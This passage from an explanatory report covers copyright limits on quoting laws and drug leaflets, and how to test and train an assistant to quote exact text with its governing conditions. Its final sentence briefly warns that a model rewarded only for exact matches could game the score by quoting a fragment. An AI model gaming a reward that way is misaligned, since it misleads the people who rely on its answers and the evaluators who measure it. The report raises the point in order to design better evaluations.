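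The organisation must still have the right to display the text. In the United States, anyone may copy the law. In Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org (2020), the US Supreme Court extended this to the notes in Georgia's official code, which a nonprofit had put online in full. A private publisher had drafted the notes for the state, including summaries of court decisions. The notes don't have the force of law, but the Court held 5–4 that copyright doesn't protect them, because the legislature is legally their author. An assistant can therefore quote a statute or these notes in full. Copyright can still protect notes that a publisher writes independently.

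Technical standards are harder because private organisations write many of the rules on wiring, fire safety and building materials, and legislatures then make them binding by referring to them. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington allowed the same nonprofit to post such standards online as fair use, partly because the nonprofit didn't charge for them. The court didn't decide whether the standards had lost their copyright when they became law. A company that sells access to an assistant can't be sure of the same result.

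The manufacturer usually owns the copyright in a product's leaflet. In SmithKline Beecham v. Watson (2000), a federal appeals court in New York let a maker of generic nicotine gum copy most of the original product's user guide because drug law required the two products to have the same labelling. An assistant can't rely on that requirement, but quoting one warning to a patient is much easier to defend than republishing a whole leaflet, and copyright doesn't protect facts such as the dose.

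### A test that covers the whole task

Before anyone tests the assistant on quoting, two experts should separately mark which questions need exact words, which passage answers each one, and which conditions must appear with that passage. If they disagree about a question, they should resolve the disagreement or drop the question, because the assistant can't be graded fairly without an agreed answer.

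Software can then check the quotation by replacing each run of spaces or line breaks with a single space and searching for the quotation in the current version of the right passage. It shouldn't remove punctuation, because a dose that has lost its decimal point would then pass as an exact copy.

The explanation needs a different check, since its words should differ from the source. Software can compare numbers, units, negations and words such as "must" and "may" in the two texts. It would flag an explanation of the lease that replaced "60 days" with "two months". The change matters because a tenant who gives notice on 1 January and leaves on 1 March has given only 59 days' notice, except in a leap year.

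An entailment model should then check whether the whole clause implies the explanation, and whether the explanation implies the whole clause. "You can give 60 days' notice by phone" fails the first check because the lease requires written notice. "You can't use this right in the first six months" passes the first check but fails the second because it leaves out how to give notice. A deliberate summary will always fail the second check, so for summaries the software should look only for the conditions on the experts' list. An average similarity score such as BERTScore can't replace these checks, because dangerous changes to the drug guide barely affected it.

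Experts should review every answer that fails and a random sample of those that pass. Without that sample, nobody learns how many errors the software misses. The reviewers need to see the whole section of the source, or they will miss the same kinds of errors as GopherCite's reward model.

Suppose an organisation runs this test with 200 questions that need a quotation, and the results are as follows.

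| Result | Answers |
|---|---|
| No quotation | 20 |
| Quotation with altered words | 9 |
| Exact quotation without the governing exception | 11 |
| Exact quotation with the exception | 160 |

The assistant quoted in 180 answers, and 171 of the quotations were exact. A report based only on string matching would give 171 ÷ 180 = 95%. But the tenant, patient or borrower got the right text in only 160 of 200 cases, or 80%. The gap arises because string matching ignores the 20 answers with no quotation and accepts the 11 with a missing exception. The overall result is the product of three rates that each look good:

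(180 ÷ 200) × (171 ÷ 180) × (160 ÷ 171) = 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.936 ≈ 0.80.

Having software copy the text would correct the nine altered quotations and raise the result from 80% to at most 84.5%. It wouldn't help with the 20 missing quotations, which are the largest group of failures. The 80% also doesn't account for errors in the explanations. If eight of the 160 good quotations came with an explanation that contradicted them, the assistant fully succeeded in only 152 cases, or 76%.

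With 200 questions, a measured rate of 80% means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 74% to 85%. The organisation should also record how serious each failure is. An answer that paraphrases a dose correctly may do no harm, but one that omits the exception could cost a tenant several months' rent.

An assistant that quoted in every answer would so far get a perfect score for deciding when to quote. The organisation therefore adds 800 questions that need no quotation, such as "What time does the office open?". The assistant quotes in 80 of these answers, so its over-quoting rate is 80 ÷ 800 = 10%. Across all the questions, it has produced 260 quotations, of which 180 were needed and 80 (31%) were not.

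That share depends on the mix of questions. If only 5% of real questions need exact words, 1,000 questions include 50 that do and 950 that don't. At the same rates, the assistant would give 45 necessary quotations and 95 unnecessary ones, so about two-thirds would be unnecessary. Users who see that many might start skipping quotations, including the necessary ones. The organisation should estimate the mix from its own records before deciding whether 10% is acceptable.

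### Benchmarks and better training examples

The best-known public citation benchmarks aren't designed to test whether an answer should have used the source's exact words. Qian and colleagues describe ALCE, which scores answers for fluency, correctness and citation quality, and CAQA, which sorts citations into supported, insufficient, contradictory and irrelevant. Both are useful for checking evidence, but there doesn't seem to be a widely used public benchmark for choosing when to quote, so an organisation will probably have to write its own questions.

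The same kind of material could train a model to choose between quoting and paraphrasing. Direct preference optimisation can favour quotation for some questions and paraphrase for others. For the tenant's question, the preferred answer could quote both sentences of the clause and the rejected one could stop after the first. For the question about opening hours, the preferred answer could be a plain sentence and the rejected one a long extract from the office's web page. Software could make many of the rejected answers by deleting an exception from a good quotation or changing "in writing" to "by phone" in a good explanation.

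The developer would have to keep the training questions separate from the test. They would also have to avoid rewarding exact matches alone, because the model could then earn full marks by quoting only "in writing" and leaving out everything else.
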